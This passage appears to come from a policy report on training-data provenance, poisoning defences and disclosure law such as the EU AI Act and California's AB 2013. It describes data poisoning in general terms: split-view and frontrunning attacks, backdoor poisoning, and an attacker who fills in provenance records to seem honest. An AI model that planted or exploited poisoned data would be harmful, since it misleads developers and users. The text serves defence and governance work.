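A map of a model's sources is less reliable if people reconstruct it afterwards from whatever documents survive. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and found 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back. The map for Olmo 3 alone has 681 items, including models that wrote, labelled or filtered the training data, which an ordinary list of datasets would leave out. Hong and colleagues argue that these models matter because faults can pass through them. They cite an early version of Claude 4 that, according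 to Anthropic's technical report, was accidentally trained on invented facts written by Claude 3 and repeated them. They therefore want disclosure rules to cover a model's earlier sources as well as the data it trained on directly.

Records would also make recalls easier. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, after illegal images were found in LAION-5B, nobody could automate the recall of models trained on it because no software connected the dataset to those models. If each model's training datasets had been listed in its metadata, someone could have identified the affected models within minutes. That wouldn't have deleted anyone's copy, but LAION could have contacted the right people.

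A developer's list of approved datasets may not match the data used in training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches of data went into training. Together with a provenance record, such a proof could show whether a recalled dataset had affected a particular model, but not whether the data was good.

Finally, developers can use provenance records to choose datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's audit to select datasets from Hugging Face. It kept datasets in English or code that had an open licence, came from recognised public-domain sources and contained no model-generated text. The aim was to avoid copyright trouble, but a developer worried about poisoning could filter by source in the same way.

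The most detailed records would let the developer remove data more precisely. If they identified who wrote each of the nurses' answers, and the 300 that promoted supplements came from three accounts, she could delete everything from those accounts and keep the rest. But she might then start to treat a complete record as a sign of honesty. That would be a mistake, because an attacker has good reason to fill in every field, and a supplement company may do so more thoroughly than a busy nurse.

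### Who bears the cost

Creators can record a dataset's provenance in a few minutes while making it, but reconstructing it later takes far more work. For each dataset in their audit, Longpre and Singh's team traced the metadata back to the original sources, sometimes through a series of code repositories, websites and papers, a search they call "onerous".

The Open Data Institute has helped add Croissant to CKAN, a program that many governments use to run their data portals, so that a portal can publish column names, data types and other details automatically. This makes documentation much easier for a small council with one data officer. But the software can only publish what the council has entered, and it can't work out who collected the figures.

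Small publishers can probably do better than they do now. The most common open licences require projects to include the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 74.2% of GitHub applications with these licences included both, compared with only 2.3% of Hugging Face datasets. Many GitHub projects are also small and unpaid. Programmers have had decades to develop habits and tools for meeting these requirements, which suggests that the low figure for datasets isn't inevitable.

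The work could also start with a few widely used datasets. In the chains that Jewitt and Li's team followed, some models declared a licence although they were trained on a dataset that declared none. A tenth of the datasets with no declared licence accounted for 89.5% of these cases. Fixing the records of a few dozen or a few hundred widely used datasets would therefore help far more people than requiring perfect records from everyone.

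Requiring detailed provenance records from everyone could do harm. A student with 500 hand-translated sentences in a rare language might not publish them if a hub demanded a full history of each one, while an attacker would make one up. Detailed records can also expose the people who did the work. One example in the Croissant specification stores the age and gender of the person who made each label, which could be enough to identify someone in a small team.

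Large companies have different reasons for saying little about their data. Cesarano and Monperrus note that contracts may forbid disclosure, training methods can be trade secrets, and admitting to a source can invite a lawsuit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books gave companies a strong financial reason to know where their data comes from, but also a reason not to publish it. As a compromise, Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed statements that confirm particular facts without revealing the rest. A company might certify that it had excluded a recalled dataset, for example. They expect companies to need some pressure from regulators or customers before adopting anything like this.

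### What governments recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Unusually, it describes two ways of poisoning public data by name, split-view and frontrunning poisoning. The agencies advise organisations to use reliable sources, check files against hashes, and require digital signatures on changes to trusted data. They also recommend a signed provenance database in which people can add entries but not alter old ones.

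This is good advice for a hospital that trains a model on its own records and a few purchased datasets, but it is much harder to apply to a web crawl. A developer can hash every page on arrival and log each later change, but this won't detect a malicious comment that was already on the page when it was crawled.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives engineers and officials a shared vocabulary. It separates poisoning that damages a model's general performance from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor. A contract or regulation can refer to these definitions, which is useful because people use "poisoning" to mean so many things. The taxonomy also describes defences and their weaknesses.

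Both documents are voluntary. A company that ignores them breaks no law, although a customer could write their recommendations into a contract.

### What the law requires

The binding rules that deal most directly with training data are in the EU's AI Act and a California law, AB 2013:

| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manage the quality of training data, including its origin, collection and preparation | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
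| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Take measures against data poisoning, where appropriate | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Publish a summary of training content and keep technical documentation | Since August 2, 2025, with an extra two years for older models |
| AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Publish a high-level summary of the datasets used | Since January 1, 2026 |

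Article 15 is the only one of these provisions that mentions data poisoning. It calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attempts to manipulate training data. The qualifier "where appropriate" leaves providers some room to argue about which measures they need, and no filter can yet guarantee that a dataset is clean. Article 10 is less specific about attacks but closer to a provenance record, since providers must know where their data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. Article 10 also requires the data to be as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

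These two articles apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They were due to take effect for most such systems in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect that July postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The Act's only explicit duty to defend against data poisoning won't apply before those dates.

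Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers the models behind most chatbots. The provider must keep technical documentation that includes where its training data came from and how it selected and filtered that data, and must give this to regulators on request. It must also give a shorter version to companies that build products on the model. The shorter version could matter a great deal to a company making a high-risk system, which will have to guard against poisoning in a model whose pretraining data it has never seen. Open-source models need a public summary of their training data but are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption spares most university projects some of the work.

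In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks companies to name large public datasets and the top 10% of crawled domains, measured by the amount of content taken from each. Small companies can list fewer domains. The AI Accountability Lab's review found that 20 summaries were missing and that no provider had named the websites it crawled, so many companies seem to be disclosing less than the Commission asks for.

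Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't seem to have announced a fine over a training-data summary. If it starts enforcing the template, outsiders could check whether a company had crawled a large propaganda site, but not whether it had crawled the mechanic's blog, which is too small to be among the top 10% of domains.

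AB 2013 requires similar information in less detail. A developer must describe the sources or owners of its datasets, roughly how much data they contain, when it was collected, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it. The law sets no penalty, so any enforcement would probably rely on California's general rules against unfair business practices.

Both transparency duties require disclosure, but neither requires the data to be safe. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on the poisoned nurses' dataset could comply with both. In California, a general description of the developer's sources could cover the dataset, and the EU template wouldn't require naming a file that small.
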